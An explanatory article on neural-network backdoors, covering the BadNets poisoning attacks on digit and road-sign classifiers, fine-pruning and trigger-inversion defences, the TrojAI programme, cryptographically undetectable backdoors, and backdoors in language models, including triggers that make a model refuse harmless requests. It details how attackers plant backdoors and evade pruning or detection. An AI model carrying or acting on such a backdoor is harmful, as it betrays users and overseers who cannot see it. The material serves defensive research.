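# BadNets and the early research on neural network backdoors

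## How the BadNets paper hid a backdoor in a neural network

A backdoor in a neural network, which some researchers call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. This feature, called the trigger, could be a sticker on a road sign or a certain phrase in a text. On other inputs the model works about as well as its user expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University described such an attack on image classifiers in August 2017 and called a network with a backdoor a BadNet.

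The attack exploited the way people obtained neural networks at the time. Training a large image network could take weeks on many processors, and many individuals and firms lacked the hardware. Some paid for outsourced training, in which a cloud service such as Google's, Microsoft's or Amazon's trains a model that the customer has specified. Others used transfer learning, which means downloading a trained network and retraining part of it for a new task, often in only a few hours on a single graphics processor. Either way, a stranger did most of the training. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues worked out what a dishonest stranger could do.

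A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, carried out by units called neurons that are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. In image networks, the early layers are usually convolutional, with a small grid of weights, called a filter, that slides across the picture and produces a high value wherever a certain pattern occurs. The last layers are fully connected and turn those values into a probability for each class.

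Training searches for weights that bring the network's outputs close to the correct labels on a set of examples. The user then tests the network on validation examples kept out of the training data and counts the correct answers. A model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs it gets right, and in most cases this is the only thing a buyer measures. Inspecting the model file reveals little, because it contains only large tables of weights.

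### What the buyer checks

Gu and colleagues set out a threat model, a statement of who can do what. The user fixes the architecture $F$ (how many layers, how many neurons in each, which non-linear function) and sends it to the trainer along with the training data. The trainer returns weights $\Theta'$. The user does not fully trust the trainer, and so measures accuracy $A$ on a validation set that the trainer has never had, and accepts the model only if

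$$A(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*.$$

The threshold $a^*$ might come from the user's experience of the task, from a simpler model trained in-house, or from the service contract.

An attacker in the trainer's seat has two aims. The malicious weights $\Theta_{\text{adv}}$ must pass that test. And on inputs with the trigger, the network must give a different answer from the one that honestly trained weights $\Theta^*$ would give. If $P(x) = 1$ marks an input that contains the trigger and $l(x)$ is the label the attacker wants, then

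$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } P(x)=1: \quad \arg\max F_{\Theta_{\text{adv}}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x),$$

where $\arg\max$ picks out the most probable class. A targeted attack forces one chosen wrong answer. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. The attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the result the attacker wanted.

The attacker may do almost anything during training, including adding examples, changing the learning algorithm's settings, and even setting the weights by hand, but may not change the architecture. This rules out a simple backdoor in which a second network looks for the trigger and a final layer overrides the first network's answer when the trigger is found. A buyer who had specified the architecture would immediately notice the extra parts. Nobody could assume that changing the weights alone would let a network with the specified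 architecture do the work of all three parts.

The better-known way to fool an image network in 2017 was the adversarial example, which Szegedy and colleagues had first demonstrated in 2013. In that attack, the network is trained normally, and the attacker searches for a small change to one input, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify it. Evtimov and colleagues had applied the idea to road signs, looking for sticker patterns that a normally trained network would get wrong. An attacker who controls the training doesn't need to search, because they can pick any sticker and train the network to respond to it.

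### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The honest network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and got 99.5% of the digits right. For a trigger, Gu and colleagues lit up either a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is always dark in the ordinary images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. (Photographs of streets offer no such reserved corner, which is one reason to treat the digits as a demonstration of the mechanism and no more.)

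BadNets planted the backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The researchers copied a random share of the training images, put the trigger in the corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In some runs, they had to adjust the step size and the number of images per training step to get the training to converge.

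The team used two labelling schemes. In the first, they labelled triggered images of one digit as another digit, and tested all 90 possible pairs. The least successful attack, which turned 1 into 5, failed on only 0.09% of triggered images. Across the pairs, the error rate on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network without a backdoor.

The second scheme, the all-to-all attack, raised the label of every triggered digit by one, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 4 became a 5. This is harder to learn than a fixed rule such as "bright pixel, therefore 5", because the network has to identify the digit before shifting the answer. Average error on clean images was 0.50% for the honest network and 0.48% for the BadNet, and the BadNet's output differed from the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered images. This BadNet would therefore meet any threshold $a^*$ that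 the honest network could meet.

The team plotted results with triggered images making up 10%, 33% and 50% of the training set. As the share grew, the network made more errors on clean images and the backdoor failed less often, but 10% was already enough for the backdoor to work. Because 10% was also the smallest share plotted, the experiment did not establish the minimum. That minimum matters most to someone trying to slip bad examples into another party's data, since a trainer who controls the whole process has little reason to limit the number.

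Some filters in the first convolutional layer appeared to respond only to the trigger, which was a hint of how the backdoor worked.

### Road signs

For a more realistic case, the team used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a photograph and then classifies them. They trained it on 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The targeted version of the attack aimed to make the network classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign. A network trained without the backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0% on images without triggers.

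| Trigger | Clean accuracy of the BadNet | Difference from the honest network | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 89.3% | −0.7 points | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | −2.9 points | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | +0.2 points | 93.7% |

In their introduction, Gu and colleagues put the loss of clean accuracy at "less than 1%". This is correct for the yellow Post-it note, the trigger they were describing, but not for the bomb. The averages also hide larger losses in individual classes. On speed-limit signs, the bomb BadNet scored 76.3%, 12 points below the clean network's 88.3%, and even the Post-it BadNet lost more than 5 points. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect in each class might well have questioned these results, but the buyer in the threat model has only a single threshold for overall accuracy and would probably have accepted all three BadNets.

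An untargeted version of the attack, which paired the yellow square with randomly chosen wrong labels, cut accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%. The honest network classified 82.0% of the same stickered signs correctly, so the sticker covering part of the sign accounts for only 8 points of the drop. The untargeted version's accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, 3.6 points below the honest network's, which the paper understates as "marginally lower".

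The researchers also stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The BadNet classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single test shows that a backdoor planted with digitally pasted stickers can carry over to a real one, but it doesn't show how often that would happen in rain, at dusk or from a moving car.

### The neurons that fire only for the trigger

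In the road-sign networks, no first-layer filters were clearly dedicated to the trigger. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs, and therefore stickers, appear in the photographs at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer, however, three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, while the other neurons behaved the same with or without it. The team compared activations averaged over clean images with activations averaged over triggered ones, so this pattern may not hold for every image.

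A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that sits in a few identifiable neurons, and the group's later work on pruning started from this idea. The backdoor's location also suggested that it might survive some retraining. People who adapt a downloaded image network commonly retrain only the fully connected layers and leave the convolutional layers unchanged, so the neurons that detect the sticker would carry over to the new model.

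### From American signs to Swedish ones

In the transfer experiment, a victim downloads the BadNet trained on American signs, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs, which come in five classes instead of three. The attacker plays no part in this retraining and can no longer realistically expect to force a chosen label. The attack therefore counts as successful if the new network classifies clean Swedish signs well and signs with the trigger badly.

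The backdoor partly survived when the American network was retrained to recognize Swedish traffic signs. The Swedish BadNet correctly classified 74.9% of signs without the trigger, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network retrained from a clean American one. The trigger still activated the same neurons as before, but it only reduced the Swedish BadNet's accuracy to 61.6%.

To increase the backdoor's effect, the attacker multiplies the incoming weights of the trigger neurons by a factor $k$ before releasing the American network. The victim then retrains it as before.

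| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| BadNet, no amplification | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| BadNet, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| BadNet, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| BadNet, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The paper's abstract summarizes these results with one figure, an average accuracy drop of 25%. This matches the amplified network at $k = 20$, whose 45.1% accuracy on triggered images is 25.1 points below the honest network's 70.2%. The plain attack produces a drop of only 13.3 points (from 74.9% to 61.6%), or 8.6 points when compared with the honest network on triggered images. The 25% is therefore a difference in percentage points, and it depends on amplification, which the abstract doesn't mention. The introduction to the 2019 version adds to the confusion by giving the 25% first and then presenting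 amplification as a way to increase the effect further.

Amplification also lowers accuracy on clean images. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop for $k = 20$, but in their own results the network scores 4.4 points below the honestly trained network and 6.6 points below the BadNet without amplification. A victim with no honestly trained network for comparison might not notice. Still, the lower accuracy makes the attack easier to detect than the original, and at $k = 100$ it is no longer well hidden.

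An independent study also found that a backdoor can survive retraining. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Yingqi Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) put a backdoor into a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, then retrained its last two layers to recognise gender instead. Accuracy on clean photographs was 76.2%, almost the same as for a network without the backdoor. On photographs with the trigger, it was 56.0%, compared with 74.8% for the network without the backdoor. Because the task and the method of planting the backdoor were both different, this suggests that the Swedish result was not peculiar to road signs.

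### Publication and priority

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg posted their preprint in August 2017 with the subtitle *Identifying Vulnerabilities in the Machine Learning Model Supply Chain*. It already included the digit, road-sign and transfer experiments. A four-page version won the award for best attack paper at a workshop on machine learning and security at that year's NIPS, the leading conference on neural networks. The workshop published no formal proceedings. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2019 with Kang Liu as an additional author and a new subtitle, *Evaluating Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*.

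Data poisoning predates BadNets. Newsome and colleagues used it in 2006 against Polygraph, a system for detecting computer viruses, and Biggio and colleagues used it in 2012 against support vector machines, an earlier kind of classifier. Most of that work aimed to make a model perform worse in general, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the model still performs well.

The idea of a neural network trojan was also older than BadNets. Geigel (2013) built a network in which one specific input released a hidden payload. The payload was malicious software encoded in the weights, and the attack relied on modified program code to interpret it. A BadNet leaves the program code unchanged and does its damage by giving a wrong answer.

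*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo et al., 2022) traces the earliest demonstrations of BadNets-style backdoors to several papers from 2017. The BadNets preprint, from NYU, came out before two of the related papers, which date from October and December. A third, by Yingqi Liu and colleagues, first circulated as a Purdue University technical report dated only 2017. Because the dates are so close, it seems fairer to say that several groups developed these attacks at about the same time. The more interesting difference between them is what each group assumed the attacker could do.

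In *Neural Trojans* (2017), Yuntao Liu, Xie and Srivastava treated the attacker as a company that sells finished networks, which is close to the NYU setting. Yingqi Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who has a finished network but none of its training data. That attacker computes a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons, generates artificial training images from the network, and retrains some of the layers. In their 2019 paper, Gu and colleagues describe this work as covering only fully outsourced training, but that overlooks the age-to-gender experiment.

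In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed the weakest attacker, one who did not know the model, could not see the training data, and could add only a few examples to it. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a collection of roughly 600,000 photographs of faces gave an attack success rate above 90%. The collection covered 1,283 people, with fewer than 500 photographs each on average, so 50 additions would make up about a tenth of the images under a typical person's name, though a single insider could still add that many.

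Chen and colleagues treated BadNets as concurrent work and objected that an attacker who controls both the model and the training data is "less realistic in practice". This objection has some force against the threat model, though customers of a cloud training service do hand over exactly that control. It has less force against the experiments, because the NYU team planted their backdoors using only mislabelled pictures, apart from the later amplification and some adjusted training settings.

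## Removing a backdoor by fine-pruning

The trigger neurons in the road-sign BadNet were inactive on ordinary inputs, so a user could remove them with little effect on how the network handled those inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this observation. (Liu here is Kang Liu, not the Yingqi Liu of the age-to-gender experiment.) They assumed the same strong attacker as before, and a defender with a trained network, some clean data, and far less computing power than training from scratch would take.

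### Three backdoors to remove

For test cases, the team rebuilt three attacks that different groups had published. In the face attack, from Chen and colleagues, a particular pair of sunglasses makes the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. The rebuilt network recognised 97.8% of clean faces and mistook every wearer of the glasses for the target.

The speech attack came from Yingqi Liu and colleagues. A noise pattern added to a recording of a spoken digit makes the network classify it as the next digit up. The network classified 99% of clean recordings correctly, and the attack succeeded 77% of the time.

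The third was the untargeted Post-it attack from *BadNets*. The rebuilt network read 85% of clean signs correctly. For this attack alone, the team defined the attack success rate as the share of accuracy that the trigger destroys,

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

and it came to 99%.

### Pruning the quiet neurons

All three networks use ReLU, a non-linear function that outputs zero whenever a neuron's weighted sum is negative. A neuron with zero output is dormant. In the pruning defence, the defender runs clean validation data through the network and records each neuron's average activation. They then remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal. They stop when accuracy has fallen further than they will tolerate. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where removing a neuron affects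 the network's behaviour more than in earlier layers.

Pruning has roughly three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them has no effect on clean accuracy or attack success. Pruning then reaches the neurons that respond only to the trigger, and attack success falls sharply while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it starts to remove neurons needed to classify clean inputs, and the defender stops when accuracy drops.

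In the three networks, the collapse came after the team had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer. A real defender would not see it happen, because they don't have the trigger. They can watch only clean accuracy, so they have to keep pruning until it suffers. When the team stopped at a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. (The starting figures vary by a point or so between passages of the paper.)

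### An attacker who expects pruning

Pruning depends on the backdoor using different neurons from those that process clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can prevent this separation. In outline, the attacker trains the network so that a small group of neurons handles both clean and triggered inputs, while the rest of the layer stays idle for both. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes only the idle ones. Pruning further to remove the backdoor also destroys the network's ability to perform its intended task.

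One neuron can serve both clean classification and the backdoor because a ReLU output has no upper limit, so the trigger can be encoded in how strongly the neuron fires. A trigger could also work by silencing neurons that clean inputs activate.

Against this attacker, pruning eventually broke the face backdoor, but by then clean accuracy was below 23%. Reducing the speech attack's success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the earlier attack. On signs, pruning lowered clean accuracy and left attack success high. The attacker gave up little to resist pruning. Only the sign attack became weaker, with a success rate of 90% instead of 99%. The paper describes clean accuracy as the same for both kinds of attack, although its results for signs are 84.9% and 82.0%.

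In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) studied networks carrying six different backdoors, including BadNets, and measured how removing each filter affected errors on clean inputs and the working of the backdoor. Some filters contributed to both, even though nobody had planned the overlap. Activity on clean data is therefore only a rough guide to which parts of a network carry the backdoor.

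### Why fine-tuning alone can fail

A defender who can train networks could continue training the backdoored network on clean data. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the network in the speech test, took less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

The difficulty lies in how training changes weights. Suppose neuron $j$ has output $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$, where $z_j = \sum_k w_{jk} a_k + b_j$ is its weighted sum. Training moves each incoming weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss $L$, which measures the network's error:

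$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z_j > 0]\cdot a_k.$$

The middle factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is dormant. If the neuron is dormant on every clean example, the gradient is always zero and its incoming weights stay as the attacker left them. Its outgoing weights don't change either, because their gradient has $a_j$ as a factor, which is also zero.

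Fine-tuning cut the success rate of the ordinary sign attack only from 99.1% to 92.1%, and that of the speech attack from 77.0% to 43.5%. The face backdoor fits the explanation less well, since fine-tuning alone removed it completely. Presumably its neurons were slightly active on clean faces, or the later layers changed enough to stop passing their signal on.

### Combining the two

Fine-pruning means pruning the network and then fine-tuning what is left. For an ordinary backdoor, pruning removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, which fine-tuning cannot change, and fine-tuning restores the clean accuracy lost to pruning. A pruning-aware attacker moves the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs activate, so pruning removes only decoys. But these backdoored neurons receive gradients when the network is fine-tuned on clean inputs, so fine-tuning can overwrite them.

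Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
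| Signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy for the traffic-sign network. The abstract reports a 0.4% drop, which may come from comparing the fine-pruned speech network (98.6%) with the ordinary speech BadNet (99.0%) rather than with the network that fine-pruning started from.

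Fine-pruning only partly removed the sign backdoor, leaving an attack success of 29% to 37%. Liu and colleagues point out that an untargeted attacker has an easier task, because any mistake on a stickered sign counts. The sticker also hides part of the sign, which by the formula above was enough to give the honest network in the original BadNets experiment an "attack success" of about 9%. The two experiments used different networks, so this is only a rough correction. Even so, the fine-pruned network still misread nearly four in ten stickered signs, which would be unacceptable in a car.

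To compare the defences, the team defined the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success and treated any loss to the defender as a gain for the attacker. They published the utility figures for speech, and those for signs and faces can be calculated from the results above.

| Task and defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
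| Speech, fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Signs, fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Signs, fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |
| Faces, fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Faces, fine-pruning | 0.978 | 0.977 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the speech figures that the defender should "always" choose fine-pruning. It does beat fine-tuning against both attacks on speech and signs. On faces, the two tie against the ordinary attack, and fine-tuning leads by a negligible 0.001 against the other. A buyer who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect still has good reason to prune first. The measure also gives equal weight to a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success, and a carmaker might weigh them very differently.

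### Was it the first effective defence?

The paper's abstract claims "the first effective defenses" against backdoors in deep networks. A later passage says "fully effective", which the sign results rule out. Fine-pruning was at least among the first defences to work on realistic networks. *Neural Trojans* had already proposed countermeasures in 2017 but tested them only on handwritten digits, and Chen and colleagues had tried limited retraining and found it ineffective. *SoK*, a 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues, names fine-pruning and Spectral Signatures, both from 2018, as the first countermeasures.

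Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove fine-pruning would always work. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and an attacker might be able to choose weights from which training on clean data leads to a nearby solution that keeps the backdoor. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning should help, since with enough noise it amounts to training from scratch, but they left open how much noise a defender would need. They also tested only convolutional networks with ReLU, not the recurrent networks then common in language processing.

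The defender also needs clean data and the skill and hardware to train a network, and customers pay for a training service partly to avoid these requirements. The hardware requirement is modest, because fine-tuning took only minutes on the team's high-end processors. The more serious limitation is that neither attacker in the experiments designed a backdoor to survive the combination of pruning and fine-tuning.

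### Later tests on images

Fine-pruning became one of the three defences that researchers most often use for comparison, according to Abad and colleagues. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison in *BackdoorBench*, testing 16 defences against 12 attacks on four image collections and four network designs. Most defences removed BadNets easily. Fine-pruning and other methods based on fine-tuning did worse when the attacker poisoned a moderate share of the training data than when the share was higher.

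Wu and colleagues attribute this to how well the network already fits clean data. Before any defence, a network with a backdoor classified 99% of the fine-tuning examples correctly when 5% of the training set was poisoned, and 92% when 10% was poisoned. A network that makes almost no errors on the clean examples gets only small gradients from them, so fine-tuning barely changes it.

In *TARE* (October 2026), Xu, Xu and Zhu re-ran eight defences with the BackdoorBench software on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 10% of the training images poisoned. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack's success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-pruning removed BadNets in all 11 runs. They also tested four attacks that spread a faint change over the whole image instead of adding a visible patch. Against these, fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and a related method called NAD together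 succeeded in 1 of 69 runs, so fine-pruning can have succeeded at most once in its 23. The strict 5% threshold counts partial reductions as failures, but the contrast with BadNets is still very large.

Even the BadNets result depended on how the attacker had trained the network. Training normally uses smaller steps towards the end. When Xu and colleagues kept the step size constant, the same three defences removed the BadNets backdoor in 15 of 33 runs, down from 33 of 33.

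They also measured what the defences do to a network with no working backdoor, which matters because a buyer usually doesn't know whether there is anything to remove. Fine-pruning lowered such a network's accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. The small losses in the 2018 paper are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a network would lose when the defender has few clean examples.

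CIFAR-10 is also an easy test. Abad and colleagues did not re-test fine-pruning, but they tested NAD, which badly reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only one of the 16 defences they chose kept accuracy high and attack success near zero at that scale.

### Language models

Anthropic found, in work cited by *Simulate and Eliminate*, that ordinary safety training does not remove a backdoor from a language model, so researchers have looked for more targeted methods. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first tried to find where the backdoor is stored. Modern language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Li and Kim undid the attacker's changes in one stretch of MLP layers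 at a time, and the backdoor kept working unless the stretch covered at least 12 layers. Pruning a single layer, as the 2018 team did, would be unlikely to remove a backdoor stored this redundantly.

Their method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model and trains each to have a different, known backdoor. Each copy has a twin trained on the same clean examples without the backdoor. Subtracting the twin's weights from the copy's leaves

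$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{backdoor}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}},$$

which is roughly the change that backdoor $i$ made. Both models began as the suspect model, so whatever backdoor it already had largely cancels out. Li and Kim look for parts of the MLP layers where these changes are large and point the same way across the copies. They reset those parts and then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples. In one of their own checks, selecting by size alone removed the backdoor just as well (10.3% attack success, against 10.7% for the full method), so the agreement between copies seems to help mainly in preserving the model's other abilities.

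One set of tests used triggers that make the model refuse harmless requests. Across five attacks on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average success rate was 82.0% with no defence, 45.6% after fine-pruning and 6.7% after the new method. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 84.8%, 61.8% and 26.5%. Li and Kim had to adapt fine-pruning to language models, using a different score to choose which neurons to prune, so these results don't test the 2018 procedure exactly.

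Antipov (2026) described fine-pruning and two newer methods in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), a November article on the Russian news site SecurityLab. One of the newer methods works on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online to customise a language model. It finds the directions in the adapter's weights that the backdoor uses and projects them out, without retraining. This reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%.

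A defender who knows something about the trigger can make a more precise edit. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports the lowest attack success among the methods it compares, across six attacks and two model families. The backdoor lay along a single direction that partly overlapped with the one controlling the model's refusals, so simply deleting the backdoor direction made the model less safe.

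Traces of a backdoor can remain even when attack success is low after such an edit. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) applied several removal methods, including fine-pruning, NEEDLE and the projection method, to LoRA adapters, then trained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. For most methods, one pass through these examples returned attack success to between 92% and 100%. With a stronger projection that they designed, attack success stayed at 0% after the first pass but rose to 43% after the second.

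A clean model given the same five examples also reached 100% by the second pass. Its starting loss was much higher, 2.27 compared with 0.40 for a cleaned adapter, so the earlier backdoor had left something behind that made relearning faster. But an attacker can exploit this only by getting poisoned examples into another round of training, and anyone who can do that could backdoor a clean model almost as quickly.

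## Detecting backdoors, from image classifiers to language models

A defender can fine-prune any network, backdoored or not, but may lose some accuracy on clean inputs. Deciding whether to trust a model is a separate problem. The defender has no inputs containing the trigger, doesn't know which wrong output the attacker wanted, and may be examining a clean model. A useful detector must find a backdoor without such inputs and without rejecting many clean models.

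### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) bases its search on the observation that a small patch is enough to push any image into the attacker's class in a network with a backdoor, while a network without one needs a much larger change to push every image into one chosen class.

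The defender starts by treating one class, $y_t$, as the possible target. A candidate trigger has a pattern $\Delta$, which is a set of pixel colours, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original picture. Stamping it on an image $x$ produces

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta.$$

The defender then searches for the mask and pattern that minimise, over a set of clean images $X$,

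$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the stamped images to $y_t$. The second penalises the size of the mask, $|m|$, the sum of its values. The software adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. The search uses gradient descent, the same method that trains networks, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

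Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class. If $M$ is the median size, the anomaly index of class $t$ is

$$a_t = \frac{\big|\,|m_t| - M\,\big|}{1.4826\cdot \text{median}_i\big|\,|m_i| - M\,\big|}.$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four made with the BadNets method and two released by Yingqi Liu's group. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks were below 2. The method found the attacker's class every time, but it also flagged classes the attacker had not targeted, 23 in a face recognition network with 1,283 classes and one in another network. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and a shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours.

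The search finds a trigger that works, but it may not be the attacker's. For the digit network, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the original and slightly smaller. For one of the networks from Liu's group, the recovered trigger was in a different place and less than a tenth of the original's size.

Even an imperfect copy of the trigger helps remove a backdoor. Wang and colleagues stamped recovered triggers on clean images, kept the correct labels, and briefly retrained each of six backdoored networks. The attack success rate fell below 7% in all six. Retraining the four BadNets among them on clean images alone left the rate above 93%.

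### Triggers that defeat the search

An attacker can evade Neural Cleanse by using a bigger trigger. On road-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14. Planting many backdoors also works, because small masks are then no longer unusual. When more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had their own triggers, Neural Cleanse could no longer reliably identify outliers, although its search still recovered the triggers.

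The basic search also assumes that one trigger sends every input to one class, which excludes several attacks in the BadNets paper. The sticker that made the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs had only one source class. The all-to-all attack had a different target for each digit, and the untargeted attack had no target. Wang and colleagues showed that searching each pair of source and target classes separately can find a backdoor with a single source, but this takes much more computation. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that a pair-by-pair search missed some affected pairs in an all-to-all BadNets attack.

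Some triggers alter the whole image rather than adding a patch. In the same tests, attacks that slightly warp the image produced small masks for both clean and backdoored pairs, so mask size could no longer be used to distinguish them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) raised the same objection in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* about triggers that change an image's style.

Inversion can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes recovered patterns that worked almost perfectly on classes nobody had poisoned. One pattern for the class "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, so the network's answer was not really a malfunction. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

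### Weight analysis and the TrojAI programme

In weight analysis, the defender checks a model's parameters for statistical signs of a backdoor, without running the model on any input. The method is fast and doesn't require guessing what the trigger looks like, but it works best when the defender has a reference set of similar models for comparison.

The largest test of both approaches was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The agency announced it in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the US standards institute NIST ran the contests. NIST and its partners trained models, about half of them with backdoors, published some for practice and withheld the rest. Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages,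 which NIST ran on the withheld models without internet access or any intervention from the teams. The collection grew to 19,264 models, covering images, text, game-playing agents and malware detection.

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as models grew, though it needed far more computing. Weight analysis did well on small models, but on large ones the backdoor's effect on the weights was too faint to stand out. Its results in the later contests may even have been inflated, because by then NIST was adding backdoors to models that had already been trained. The weights therefore moved little from a common starting point, which made the changes easier to detect.

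Throughout the programme, detectors kept flagging ordinary mistakes as backdoors, and NIST had to make its test models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples to reduce these false alarms. Models also develop "natural trojans", shortcuts that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit one of these just like a deliberate backdoor, so detecting one may still be useful to a buyer, but it is poor evidence that the supplier tampered with the model.

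Detectors that worked on images also often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial new work for each domain. In 2024, the programme added contests for removing backdoors, but Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

### What cryptography rules out

All these detectors depend on the attacker leaving some recognisable trace. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in some settings an attacker can avoid leaving one. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

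Their first theorem concerns black-box access, where the inspector can submit inputs and see only the answers. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that checks for a valid digital signature in the fine details of the input. Anyone can verify such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one, so nobody else can find an input that sets off the backdoor. This works for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. An inspector with the full model still couldn't find a triggering input, but might well notice the signature checker, which isn't hidden. The buyer in the BadNets threat model might notice it too, having specified the architecture.

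The second theorem covers white-box access, in which the inspector sees every weight and all the training data. It applies to a much narrower kind of model, a network with one hidden layer of the form

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

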